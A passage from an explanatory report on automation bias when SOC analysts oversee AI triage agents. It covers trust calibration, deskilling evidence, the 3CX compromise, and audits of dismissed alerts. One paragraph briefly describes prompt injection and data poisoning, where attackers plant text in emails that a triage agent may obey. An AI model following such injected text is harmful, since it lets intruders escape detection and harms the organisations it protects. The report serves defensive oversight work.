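| Mandiant, North Korean IT workers | 122 days |
| Sophos, all | 3 days |
| Sophos, customers it already monitored | 2 days |
| Sophos, other customers | 5 days |

The companies see different victims. Most of Sophos's cases came from customers whose systems it was already monitoring, and 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees. The type of attacker also matters, because a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, while a spy wants to stay hidden. Mandiant's overall median rose from 11 days the year before, which Kutscher attributes largely to attackers getting better at evading defences.

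Both sets of figures leave out undetected intruders. They probably also understate the delay after an agent miss, because an intruder whose alert the agent dismissed has already got past one of the defences that keep the median low. Someone outside the organisation may also be the first to find the intruder. In Mandiant's investigations, organisations found the first evidence themselves only 52% of the time.

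By then, the SOC may be unable to learn from the mistake. Intruders using one backdoor, a program that gives hidden access, stayed for nearly 400 days, but organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. Sophos found that cases with logs missing because of short retention had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days, or even 24 hours, by default. A SOC might still have the agent's verdict but be unable to tell whether the evidence supported it.

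Defenders also tend to discover attacks after the damage is done. In Sophos's cases, attackers stole data about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before anyone detected it.

### What early experience does to trust

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed how trust changed within a single session. Participants triaged a series of simulated alerts, some clearly benign, some clearly malicious and some borderline or misleading. An AI tool recommended a priority and severity for each alert, with a brief explanation, and its recommendations were sometimes wrong.

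Participants who saw a run of correct recommendations early on often began accepting them almost automatically. They decided faster, disagreed with the tool less and described their later decisions as "obvious". Those who saw misleading recommendations early tended to keep checking and overriding the tool, even after it started getting alerts right. Trust changed abruptly and then settled, and a serious failure was more likely to shift it than a gradual improvement.

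Someone who gave every outcome equal weight would reach the same estimate of the tool's accuracy whether its one error in twenty came first or last. If the tool might have changed, for example after a software update, recent results should count more than early ones. These participants seem to have given the early results the most weight.

The evidence is thin, however. The paper gives few numbers and omits how many people took part, and not all of them were professional analysts. The main finding is also hard to interpret. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, and the tool behaved the same way for all of them, but some participants may have noticed its early errors while others missed them. In that case, the result may only mean that people who are careful at the start stay careful. To show that early errors cause lasting scepticism, researchers would have to randomly assign people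 to see the errors early or late.

If the effect is real, excessive trust should be harder to correct in a SOC than excessive distrust. An analyst who automatically accepts the agent's dismissals stops collecting the evidence that would show which dismissals were wrong, while a sceptic who keeps checking still learns how often the agent is right.

### Distrust and the work of checking

Malamas and Koutras cite *Human factors in AI-driven cybersecurity* (2025), by Hagen, Øverlier and Helkala, for two patterns: some analysts defer to the system despite signs that they shouldn't, and others who had bad early experiences with it remain sceptical after it has improved.

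ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) reports survey answers from 856 cybersecurity professionals who use AI. Over the past year, 65% said they had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% said they had spent more time reviewing or validating AI output. Over-reliance was their most common serious worry about more autonomous systems, cited by 62%.

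These answers don't show that people check each result more carefully. For example, an analyst might have used AI on ten alerts a day last year and checked each for five minutes, for a total of 50 minutes. If the analyst now uses it on 60 alerts a day and checks each for one minute, the total has risen to an hour, but each verdict gets a fifth of the time. The respondents also worked across cybersecurity, not only in SOCs, and 24% said their employers often or very often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI had produced it.

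Checking AI output also takes time and effort. Among people whose stress had risen because of AI, 76% spent more time deciding whether to trust it, compared with 57% of those whose stress had fallen. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes a similar finding from 32 interviews with security professionals. AI reduced the number of alerts, but people still had the strain of interpreting explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails, so a SOC could reduce alert fatigue and still exhaust its analysts.

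Tired analysts may then check less. A few of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed admitted that they didn't always verify a language model's output, and interviewees named fatigue, time pressure and growing familiarity among the causes of over-reliance. One SOC manager expected people to get used to the model until "they skip the review, because it's easier". If that prediction is right, the same team could report heavy checking one year and over-reliance the next.

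The same person can also distrust a model and rely on it too much. Most of those practitioners wanted a human to verify the model's output, and over-reliance was the risk they rated highest. A majority also wanted models to err towards false positives, because a person can discard a false alarm but may never hear about a missed attack. Agents tuned this way would miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, which are the errors analysts notice. Analysts could then take escalations less seriously without becoming any more suspicious of dismissals.

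### Whether people lose the skill

Working with an agent for a long time might leave analysts less able to work without one. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on a screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance falls after AI is introduced. In it, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Across 1,443 procedures, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

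According to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), the examination date determined which patients had AI once it was available, so doctors were not reserving it for those most likely to have growths. But the patients could still have differed between the two periods, and Sánchez lists seasonal variation and other trends as possible explanations.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway, who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

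| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided results changed significantly between the first and last phases. After adjustment, the inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappeared. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the group's result is particularly uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

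The studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after AI is removed. If so, the Polish doctors may have become used to having help without losing the underlying skill. A SOC resembles the Polish centres, because analysts who use an agent on most alerts still have to work alone when it fails or doesn't cover a type of alert.

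Other research gives less reason for concern. Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at one centre that had AI in half of its examination units. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over that long for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better without it than conventionally trained doctors, but the study covered only six people.

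The evidence for SOCs consists of opinions. ISC2 found that 37% of respondents said AI had reduced hands-on learning at work, while 36% said it hadn't. An analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expected skills to erode as map-reading has, until SOCs could no longer function without language models. But a security chief in the same study said new staff were learning the job much faster with an AI training tool.

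Evidence from colonoscopy may understate the risk for SOCs. A doctor who uses AI still examines the whole bowel and so keeps practising. Under a resolve-benign policy, an analyst never sees the alerts the AI dismisses and gets no practice on them. Analysts may first lose their knowledge of what normal activity looks like on their network, which they need to recognise a benign trigger. They might get better at recognising attacks, because attacks are more common among the alerts that remain.

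### When errors depend on an opponent

The largest difference between hospitals and SOCs is that attackers can adapt to a SOC's tools, whereas tumours do not change their appearance in response to a hospital's software.

One option for attackers is to do only things that look legitimate, and they already do much of this. In 67% of the cases Sophos examined, the root cause was a compromised identity, such as a stolen or guessed password, and attackers often used ordinary commercial software for remote access once inside. Such activity resembles an employee at work, so the alert it produces looks like a benign trigger. Attackers also launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, when fewer people are likely to be watching. These habits are older than AI triage agents, so they don't show that attackers are adapting to agents, but an agent trained to dismiss benign triggers would face the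 same problem as an analyst.

Some attackers avoid triggering any alert. According to Kutscher, espionage groups target devices, such as routers, that usually lack standard monitoring software. If no tool raises an alert, the agent has nothing to assess, and a recall figure based only on alerts would not include the attack.

An attacker could also flood the queue with harmless alerts to hide a real one. An agent doesn't get tired, so it should cope with this better than people do, but it would still escalate some of the harmless alerts. In the example queue, 10,000 extra harmless alerts would add 500 escalations. Analysts would have 1,855 escalations to investigate instead of 1,355, and precision would drop from 63% to 46%. An attacker could cause alert fatigue this way even if the agent worked as designed.

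Finally, an attacker can try to influence the agent through the data it reads. A triage agent has to read material written by outsiders, such as suspicious emails, and a language model may treat text in that material as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Thurner and colleagues left it off the list of risks they showed interviewees, but many raised it anyway, along with data poisoning, the corruption of the data a model learns from. One analyst said that no reliable defence against prompt injection existed. Some of the concern came from demonstrations, so the interviews don't show how often real attackers try it or succeed.

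All of this makes an agent's past accuracy a weaker guide to its future accuracy. Recall is an average over past attacks. Suppose 90% of those attacks were conspicuous and the agent caught 98% of them, while 10% were quiet and it caught 68%, for an overall recall of 95%. If attackers notice that the quiet approach works better, and quiet attacks grow to half of the total, recall falls to 83% with no change in the agent. In the example queue, missed attacks would rise from 45 to 153, or from one in 212 dismissed alerts to one in 63.

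Attackers who adapt can also defeat the protection of having several chances to catch them. An intrusion may set off three alerts. If the agent had an independent 5% chance of missing each one, it would miss all three in about one in 8,000 such intrusions. But if the attacker has found a pattern that the agent reliably classifies as harmless, the agent may dismiss all three for the same reason, and the chance of missing them all could be close to 100%.

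Clinical software also makes systematic errors, since some cancers are hard for both AI and people to see. But those cancers don't become more common because the software misses them, whereas attackers can switch to methods that an agent misses. Analysts' experience doesn't warn them of this change, because the resulting misses are the errors they are least likely to discover. An analyst who rightly trusts an agent in January might therefore be over-relying on it by June without having changed how they work.

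### The 3CX compromise

In March 2023, many organisations dismissed correct detections of an attack because the malware came from a source they trusted. 3CX makes software for business phone calls, which it says more than 600,000 companies use. Attackers had inserted malicious code into its desktop app, so customers received the malware from their usual supplier. According to NCSC New Zealand's *Supply Chain Attack against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023), the compromised versions also carried the digital signature that normally shows software is genuine.

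On 22 March, the security company SentinelOne (2023) began to see a spike in detections of the app. Its product detected the app by its behaviour and stopped the installers from running. An automated tool had caught an attack that nobody had seen before, the kind that some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees thought language models would always fail against. The problem was how people then responded.

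That day, customers began discussing the detections online as possible false positives, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* (2023). Goodin (2023) reported in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that the company's support team knew about the detections but took no action for a week. The security company CrowdStrike made the attack public on 29 March.

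3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. In Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he says staff checked the app on VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, and got the all-clear. They checked again a few days later with the same result. He added that such detections were "not unusual for VoIP apps", or internet phone apps such as 3CX's.

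This explanation partly fits both clinical findings. Earlier false alarms about similar apps made the first alert easier to doubt, as in alarm fatigue. 3CX then accepted an automated all-clear, the kind of result with which automation bias tends to be strongest. Neither effect is proven, because staff did check the alert and nobody knows what they would have concluded without the scan.

Their doubt was understandable. Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, pointed out that Microsoft's security software had wrongly flagged many Zoom links as malicious that same week. Blocking the 3CX app was also disruptive. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that a customer complained, "You demolished my call center", after the company's product correctly blocked the app and stopped all calls for a day.

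The mistake was to treat the scan as a strong second opinion. If one in 100 alerts of this kind is real, a clean result from a scanner that catches 95% of malware reduces the chance that an alert is real to about one in 2,000. But antivirus products are much worse at recognising new malware inside trusted software. If the scanner catches only 10% of such attacks, a clean result reduces the chance only from 1% to 0.9%. Scanning the app again a few days later added little, because the second scan was likely to miss the same malware.

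Other signs that seemed reassuring were weak evidence for similar reasons. Many customers reported the same detection at once, which could suggest a faulty detection rule, but a compromised update would also reach many customers at once. According to NCSC New Zealand, the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers, so anyone who looked for suspicious connections on the first day could have found none.

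Fortinet, another security company, says that many organisations went beyond closing the alert and set their security products to make exceptions for the app, and that some of these exceptions were too broad. An exception turns one wrong judgement into a rule that suppresses later warnings. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON's supply chain attack* advised against creating exceptions for certain 3CX alerts, whichever security product raised them.

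An AI triage agent could have made the same mistake for the same reasons. It would have found a known supplier, a valid signature, a clean scan and an online discussion in which customers called the detection false. It might instead have linked the alerts across many computers and found the pattern suspicious. But if it had learned from analysts' earlier decisions, it would have learned from a growing number of 3CX alerts wrongly closed as benign. After 29 March, a SOC could have corrected those labels if it went back to look for them.

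## Measures against over-reliance and the evidence for them

A SOC can try to prevent over-reliance by changing its alerts, the agent's display, the analysts' training or the way it checks dismissed alerts. Hospitals and laboratories have tested several of these measures, with modest results, but there is very little evidence from SOCs.

### Fewer false alarms at the source

Hospitals reduce false alarms mostly through routine changes. Nurses prepare the skin before attaching heart-monitor electrodes, replace the electrodes daily and set alarm limits to suit each patient. They can also delay low-oxygen alarms so that brief dips don't set them off. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, cite estimates that a 15-second delay removes about half of these alarms and a 19-second delay about 70%. They also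 cite work by Cvach and colleagues in which daily electrode changes cut alarms per bed by 47% in one unit and 44% in another, while the number of high-priority alarms stayed the same.

Yousefinya and colleagues taught these methods to 60 intensive-care nurses at a large hospital in southern Iran. Each nurse attended six four-hour sessions. Two of the researchers observed the unit for 100 hours before the course and 100 hours after it.

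| In 100 hours of observation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| True alarms, including technical faults | 142 | 267 |
| Alarms that a nurse answered | 299 | 324 |
| Alarms that nobody answered | 298 | 175 |
| Alarms that received an effective response | 270 (38.9%) | 245 (46.9%) |

False alarms fell by 54%, and staff left fewer alarms unanswered. The share of alarms that received an effective response rose only because there were fewer alarms. The number of effective responses fell slightly while the number of true alarms nearly doubled, so at least 22 true alarms in the second period received no effective response.

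The study had no control group, and having different patients in the two periods could explain much of the change. A third of the drop in false alarms came from breathing-rate alarms, which fell from 107 to 6. Only 14% of the later alarms came from monitors that nurses had adjusted for the patient.

A SOC can make similar improvements by correcting bad location data, tuning detection rules and grouping related alerts. Delaying alerts is harder to adopt, because a suspicious sign-in doesn't clear by itself and waiting gives an intruder more time. Tuning also takes engineers' time, and an attacker may exploit any pattern a tuned rule ignores.

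Nobody has shown that such programmes reduce alarm fatigue itself. Klopfenstein and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had not yet used the validated Charité questionnaire in a trial of any remedy. Even a successful programme would give analysts no new reason to check the alerts the agent dismisses.

### Asking for a judgement first

One measure is to have the analyst examine the alert and record a decision before seeing the agent's verdict, which then serves as a second opinion. Lyell and colleagues recommend that clinicians use prescribing software this way, making every effort to find errors themselves and treating the software as an independent check.

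The most encouraging example is the German breast-screening software, whose warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses after radiologists had called the mammograms normal. This shows that software can catch people's mistakes, but a SOC also needs its analysts to notice when the triage agent is wrong.

Having people decide before they see the software's advice does not always prevent over-reliance. In Goddard and colleagues' experiment, family doctors chose a drug first, and wrong advice still led them to change some correct answers. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were also told to examine the films first, and they did worse than readers without the software. A SOC could reduce this problem by sending cases where the analyst and the AI agent disagree to a second analyst, so that the first can't simply accept the agent's answer.

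If the agent misses 20% of malicious emails, the error rates in Microsoft's phishing trial suggest that about 3.4% would escape both the agent and analysts who had not seen its verdict, compared with the 9.2% calculated earlier for analysts who see the verdicts from the start. These figures are probably optimistic, because the planted misses were likely easier to recognise than real ones.

The extra protection would add a lot of work. Analysts working without verdicts flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had dismissed. With the agent's own false flags included, about 324 of the 881 harmless emails in a batch of 1,000 would need a second look, compared with about 144 if analysts saw the verdicts first. Analysts would also have to judge every email unaided, which would remove most of the time saving that justified buying the agent. None of the SOC studies described earlier tested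 this arrangement, and it seems practical only for a small group of alerts, such as those involving administrator accounts.

### Showing uncertainty

An agent could instead show how likely each alert is to be an attack, so that analysts know which verdicts to check. The probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the alerts given a 5% chance of being attacks are attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a display with a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based partly on the harm a missed attack would cause.

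In a simulation using a public set of network traffic records, the proposed display reportedly reduced losses "by orders of magnitude" compared with a poorly designed one. However, the simulation used fixed rules in place of analysts. With the poor display, the rule escalated alerts only at a probability of 70% or more, compared with about 9% for the proposed display. Because the simulation treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the lower threshold had a large built-in advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to either display.

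The uncertainty label also needs to be changed. It marks an alert as highly uncertain if its probability is between 45% and 55%, and a safety rule escalates these alerts even when they fall below the threshold. With a threshold of 9%, the rule has no effect because these alerts are all above the threshold already. An alert with a 9% probability, where the decision is closest, gets the label "low uncertainty". A SOC that uses such labels should centre them on its own threshold.

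Evidence from studies with people is limited. In Rajhans's experiment, showing only the AI's confidence led to the fewest correct decisions of the four explanation styles. Uncertainty displays could also make confident mistakes harder to catch, because an analyst who spends more time on doubtful verdicts has less time for the rest, including attacks that the agent is almost sure are harmless.

Displaying a probability is easy, but calibrating it requires alerts whose true cause is known. A SOC that never reviews dismissed alerts will have few of these for dismissals, the verdicts it most needs to calibrate.

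### Training and warnings

Lyell and colleagues describe earlier attempts to make people verify automated advice, including exposing them to the automation's failures, teaching them about automation bias and prompting them to check. They conclude that these measures have had little success. Much of this research comes from outside medicine. For example, they cite a study of aircrews for training and prompts.

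In one experiment, students received a clear warning to check the drug reference and to believe it over the software if the two disagreed. They still missed far more of the dangerous medicines when using faulty software than when using none.

Every student heard the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. Qazi and colleagues' trial of AI-trained physicians has the same gap. The evidence shows that people can remain badly misled after training and warnings, but it doesn't show that training has no effect.

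A general warning that some verdicts are wrong is hard to act on because it doesn't identify which ones. An analyst who took it literally would have to check every verdict, and even that may not be enough because of the "looking but not seeing" errors described earlier.

Training in the task itself looks more promising. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, trainee radiologists who had completed a breast-imaging placement were much better at rejecting wrong risk estimates, although they also had more experience generally. A SOC might therefore gain more by teaching analysts what normal activity looks like on its network than by teaching them about automation bias. Giving ten analysts 20 hours each of either kind of training would take a total of 200 working hours away from the alert queue.

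### Planted test alerts

A SOC can insert alerts from simulated attacks among the real ones, attach a false "benign" verdict to them, and see whether analysts notice. Airport X-ray software does something similar by adding images of weapons to the pictures of passengers' bags. If the SOC then tells analysts the results, they learn about misses that would otherwise stay hidden for months.

Microsoft's trial showed that planted alerts are useful for measurement, but it did not test whether planting them keeps people careful. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Lyell and colleagues report that exposing people to automation failures has a poor record.

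Planting test attacks might still help with the rare-target effect. If 1,000 dismissed alerts contain five real attacks, adding 45 planted ones would raise the share of attacks from 0.5% to nearly 5%, and analysts might then notice more of the five real ones. The planted attacks would have to resemble real ones closely, or analysts would learn to recognise the tests.

Measuring a catch rate precisely takes many planted alerts. If analysts catch 11 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 32% and 77%. If they catch 55 of 100, the range narrows to about 45% to 65%. The SOC also has to build the simulated attacks, remove them from its records and stop anyone from locking a real account in response to one. The tests can include only attacks that somebody has thought of.

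### Random audits of dismissed alerts

In an audit, people thoroughly investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts. Unlike a planted test, an audit can reveal attacks that nobody anticipated. However, finding no attacks in the sample does not rule them out among the other dismissed alerts.

Suppose a proportion *p* of dismissed alerts are attacks, and a reviewer who recognises every attack examines *n* of them at random. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

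(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 1% of dismissed alerts were attacks, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no attacks in 300 reviews, so finding none supports the claim that the rate is below 1%. To support the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would need to check 3,000 dismissed alerts and find no attacks.

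The next table applies this to the 9,535 dismissed alerts in the example queue. It shows the time needed at 1.8 minutes per alert (the speed in the phishing trial) and at 45 minutes per alert (the median for a thorough investigation in Kohgadai's survey).

| Reviews, all clean | Upper limit on miss rate | Attacks that could remain | Time at 1.8 minutes | Time at 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
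| 300 | 1% | 95 | 9 hours | 225 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 30 hours | 750 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 90 hours | 2,250 hours |

A miss rate below 1% would allow up to 95 missed attacks. The agent escalated only 855 attacks, so its recall could be as low as 90%. In the example, 45 of the dismissed alerts are attacks, but a sample of 300 dismissed alerts would contain none of them about a quarter of the time.

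If a SOC finds one miss in *n* reviews, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if it finds two, to about 6.3/*n*. With one miss, it would need about 470 reviews to support "below 1%". The SOC should choose the sample size in advance, because an auditor who stops as soon as the result looks good tends to report too low a rate.

Audits work poorly when attacks are very rare. In a SOC where one alert in 10,000 is an attack, an agent that dismissed everything would wrongly dismiss only 0.01% of alerts. An audit of 3,000 alerts would find no attacks about 74% of the time, even though the agent had missed every one. For such a SOC, running simulated attacks through the agent is a more practical way to check its recall, at least for known kinds of attack.

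#### Why reviewers should not see the verdict

The formula holds only if reviewers recognise every attack they examine. If they recognise only a proportion *c*, the limit becomes 3/(*c* × *n*). After 300 clean reviews, the limit would be 1.2% at the 83% catch rate in Microsoft's trial without the agent's verdict, and 1.9% at the 54% catch rate with it. It would be 4.8% at the 21% catch rate from Alberdi and colleagues' unmarked mammograms.

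A reviewer who knows the verdict is therefore more likely to repeat the agent's mistake and record it as a correct dismissal. Hiding the verdict does not fix this if reviewers know that the agent dismissed every alert in the batch. A better method is to mix the sampled alerts into the ordinary queue, without verdicts, and include some planted attacks to estimate *c*.

Analysts raise more false flags when they review emails without seeing the verdict. At the trial's rates, they would wrongly flag about 105 of 300 harmless emails without the verdict and 42 with it, and someone would have to resolve those flags. Waiting a few weeks before the audit could help, as long as the logs still exist. For example, a reviewer checking a 3CX alert on 22 March 2023 would probably have found a trusted program and a clean scan, but one checking it in April would have known about the attack.

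#### Sampling the costly alerts more heavily

A simple random sample consists mostly of common alerts, which may not be the most important ones. Suppose 500 of the 9,535 dismissed alerts involve administrator accounts. A random sample of 300 would include about 16 of them, and if reviewers found no misses among those 16, the SOC could conclude only that the miss rate for this group is below about 17%. If the SOC instead reviewed 150 administrator alerts and 150 others and found no misses, it could conclude that the miss rate is below about 2% in each group.

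The SOC must still choose the alerts within each group at random. An experienced analyst who picks out alerts that look suspicious may find more attacks, but the SOC can't use the result to estimate the miss rate. It must also weight the results by the size of each group. If it finds one miss among the 150 administrator alerts and none among the others, its best estimate is about three missed attacks in the whole pile (500 ÷ 150). If it treated the 300 as a simple random sample, it would estimate about 32.

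### What the standards and the law require

Hospitals have alarm rules that SOCs lack. The international standard IEC 60601-1-8 sets requirements and tests for alarm systems in medical electrical equipment. Its 2020 amendment defines clinically actionable and non-actionable alarms, which gives hospitals a common way to count them. Klopfenstein and colleagues adapted the definition to label alarms automatically from patient records. For example, an alarm counts as actionable if staff changed a patient's medication or breathing support within a set time, but not if they only examined the patient or repositioned a sensor.

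A SOC could label its alerts the same way, by checking whether an analyst reset a password or isolated a computer soon afterwards. But this method would label an ignored attack as non-actionable, so although it measures how much work alerts create, it can't identify what people missed.

In 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, introduced an alarm-safety goal that required hospitals to make alarm management a priority and identify their most important alarms. From 2016 they also had to train staff and set policies on matters such as who may change or switch off an alarm. The IEC standard governs equipment, while this goal made hospital leaders responsible for how staff use it. A SOC similarly needs someone to decide who may suppress a rule or let the agent close a new type of alert.

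Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it.

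Awareness is the type of remedy with the weakest evidence. The article also makes a more demanding requirement, that overseers be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers of an agent that dismisses thousands of alerts would struggle to do this without sampling the dismissals. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

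#### Whether Article 14 covers SOC triage agents

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary SOC triage agent is not one. The closest high-risk category is safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. But recital 55 (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*) excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes".

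The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes an AI system, much like a SOC tool, that monitors an energy grid's networks, identifies suspicious activity and alerts security staff. The Commission classifies it as outside the high-risk category and notes that it operates independently of the systems controlling the physical grid. An agent that could also shut down grid equipment for safety reasons might be treated differently. A tool that evaluates employees' behaviour might be too, because the AI Act has a separate high-risk category for employment.

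These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also state that the examples are not exhaustive and may change. Still, the recital and the example support the same conclusion, and only an unusual SOC product would fall under Article 14.

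The article does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law, such as many medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

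Article 4 of the Act does apply to SOCs that use AI in the EU. It requires organisations that provide or use any AI system to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The July 2026 amendment clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A SOC could therefore meet this duty with a training course without knowing how often its analysts miss the agent's mistakes.

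### Removing the reviewer or keeping a sample

The first argument for ending human review of dismissed alerts is the time it takes. When attacks are rare, reviewing every dismissed alert can take many hours for each attack found, and the same analysts could investigate escalations or search for intruders that no tool has detected. Reviewers also mistake some harmless alerts for attacks.

A reviewer who approves nearly everything may also do harm by making the process look safer than it is, whereas a SOC that closes dismissed alerts automatically at least knows that nobody has checked them. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, warns that people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

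But if nobody looks at the dismissed alerts, the SOC can't tell whether the agent is getting worse, which is the main argument for continuing to review a sample. A sample of 300 adds little direct protection, because it covers only 3% of the example's dismissed alerts and would contain one or two of the 45 missed attacks.

In the earlier example of attackers switching to quieter methods, missed attacks rose from one in 212 dismissals to one in 63. Suppose the SOC audits 300 dismissals a month, its reviewers recognise 83% of the attacks, and it investigates the agent whenever they find four or more in a month. Before the switch, it would investigate needlessly in about 3% of months. After the switch, it would have about a 56% chance of noticing the change in the first month and an 80% chance of noticing within two. For reported emails, each audit would take roughly nine hours plus the time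 spent on false flags. For alerts that take 45 minutes each, an audit would take 225 hours, so many SOCs would have to use a smaller sample and would notice the change later.

The audits would also give analysts practice on the kinds of alerts they no longer normally see and provide the labelled cases needed to calibrate the agent's probabilities. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them in a SOC.

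Sampling is a poor safeguard where a single miss could be ruinous. If the agent wrongly dismisses the takeover of an administrator's account, a 3% sample has a 97% chance of missing it. A SOC could reasonably use sampling for reported newsletters and still have analysts review every alert of the few types where one mistake would be unacceptable, preferably without seeing the agent's verdict.
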